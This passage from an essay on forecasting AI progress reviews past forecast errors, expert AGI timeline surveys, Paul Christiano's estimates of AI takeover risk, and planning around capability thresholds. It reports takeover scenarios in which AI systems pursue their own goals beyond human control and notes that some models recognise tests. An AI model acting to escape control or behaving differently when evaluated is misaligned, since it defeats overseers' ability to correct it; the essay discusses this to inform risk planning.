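Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd says a good rule would have been to expect whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months.

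The miss on FrontierMath is easier to interpret in years than in percentage points, because a model's score tends to rise slowly at first and then quickly, so a small error in timing can produce a large error in the score. But Todd had not expected 97% until 2030, so his timing was off by more than three years. Someone who had used his forecast to schedule three years of preparation would hardly have started. Most people's forecasts for 2026 were lower than his.

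Forecasts about one danger may have been off by more years. In a study of how AI might affect the risk of epidemics, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that AI had crossed a critical threshold in early 2025, though most experts had not expected this before 2030.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none. As with the Soviet missiles, forecasters may be wrong about what a technology can do but right about its use, or the reverse.

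Other scorecards suggest instead that forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by August, four had failed because they expected too much too soon, including Hinton's on radiologists and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario of very rapid progress, and calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They later raised this figure to about 75%.

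These results are compatible because they concern different people. Many bold public claims were premature, whereas the typical member of a forecasting panel was too cautious. Todd also chose his own examples, and they are not independent. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last. It did, which probably accounts for much of the table. All six errors therefore running in the same direction is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent and equally likely to go either way, in which case it would happen only once in 32 times.

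### What current forecasts disagree about

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To count, a commercially available system had to meet two conditions:

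- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The medians are also conditional on most of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that agreement. If it does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, although this method is only approximate for a group.

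In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, gave a much more urgent warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and people can no longer stop them. He put the risk over those three years at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible. A week later he said in an interview that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but said he spoke as a private citizen.

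The panel gave a date by which it thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened, and Christiano gave the chance of a disaster in a short period. Someone can reasonably worry about a 10% risk next year while expecting nothing to happen for decades. The two forecasts are also about different events. A system could be dangerous inside a company before anyone could buy it, or while it was still too expensive to replace an accountant. Cheap AI could also outperform professionals at everything without trying to take over.

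Even so, the two cannot be fully reconciled. Christiano also sees about a one in three chance that superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) will exist within a year if there is no slowdown. Such a system would probably meet most of the panel's conditions soon afterwards, and the panel gave only about a 20% chance of that by 2039. Part of the difference may be that the panel answered before the rapid progress of the summer and autumn. While the panel's survey was still open, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for one of Anthropic's models, already close to the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

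Christiano's warning also implies a deadline for protecting training algorithms from theft. He wants companies to stop improving the algorithms until they can protect them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's estimate that fixing security would take at least months and possibly six to twelve. If it took six to twelve months and superintelligence came in twelve, a company that started now would finish up to six months early, and one that waited six months would probably finish late. Christiano acknowledges that few people share his view.

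### How to plan with unreliable forecasts

The recent errors are a good reason to take short timelines more seriously than most forecasters did in 2025, but they do not justify making every current forecast three years earlier. Forecasters may already have corrected for these errors, as Todd says he did by the end of 2025. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Eighteen months in one field is too little evidence to predict the size, or even the direction, of the next error.

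Planning around the median is therefore risky. By the experts' figures, someone who needs six years to prepare and starts in 2044 will be ready by 2050, with about a 40% chance of being too late. Starting in 2033 reduces this to about 20%. The earlier start is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the burden of eleven more years of readiness, which is more plausible for an irreversible disaster than for a new tax rule.

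Ord describes how Enrico Fermi and Szilard disagreed in 1939 about what it meant to be conservative. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions. Fermi's approach suits a scientist who does not want to publish a false result, but Szilard's is better for someone responsible for safety. The missile gap shows that Szilard's approach can still go wrong when the precaution is to build more weapons.

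### Waiting for observed capability

A planner could promise to act once a technology reaches a certain level, without setting a date. The Americans took a similar approach in 1961. They reasoned that the Soviet Union could not add 100 or more launchers a year from 1963 unless it started a large construction programme within the next year, which they expected to detect. Launch sites were taking more than 18 months to complete, so the first signs of construction would give useful warning.

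This works only if the sign appears early enough before the danger. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 8 hours, and the safeguard takes six months to prepare. If the horizon doubles every four months, work has to start one and a half doublings earlier, at about 2.8 hours. If it doubles every two months, work has to start three doublings earlier, at 1 hour. So anyone who sets the threshold still has to forecast the pace of progress, though only for the next few months.

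Progress can also come in jumps. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened in April 2026, the best published time horizon was 1.5 hours. Eighteen days later, METR published a figure of just over 3 hours. A company that had promised to act at 2 hours would have had no warning until the published figure had already passed 3 hours.

People must also agree on what a measurement means. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if AI reached various levels of ability at AI research. It reports significant disagreement about what such measurements imply. If experts disagree, a company can reach its threshold and still argue that it need not act. Christiano doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough for people to notice when things start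 to go wrong and respond properly. This is harder still because some models recognise tests and some tests become outdated within months.

Thresholds work best for measures that people can put in place quickly, such as restricting access to a model. Some safeguards, like the post-quantum standards, take far longer to prepare than any likely warning would allow.
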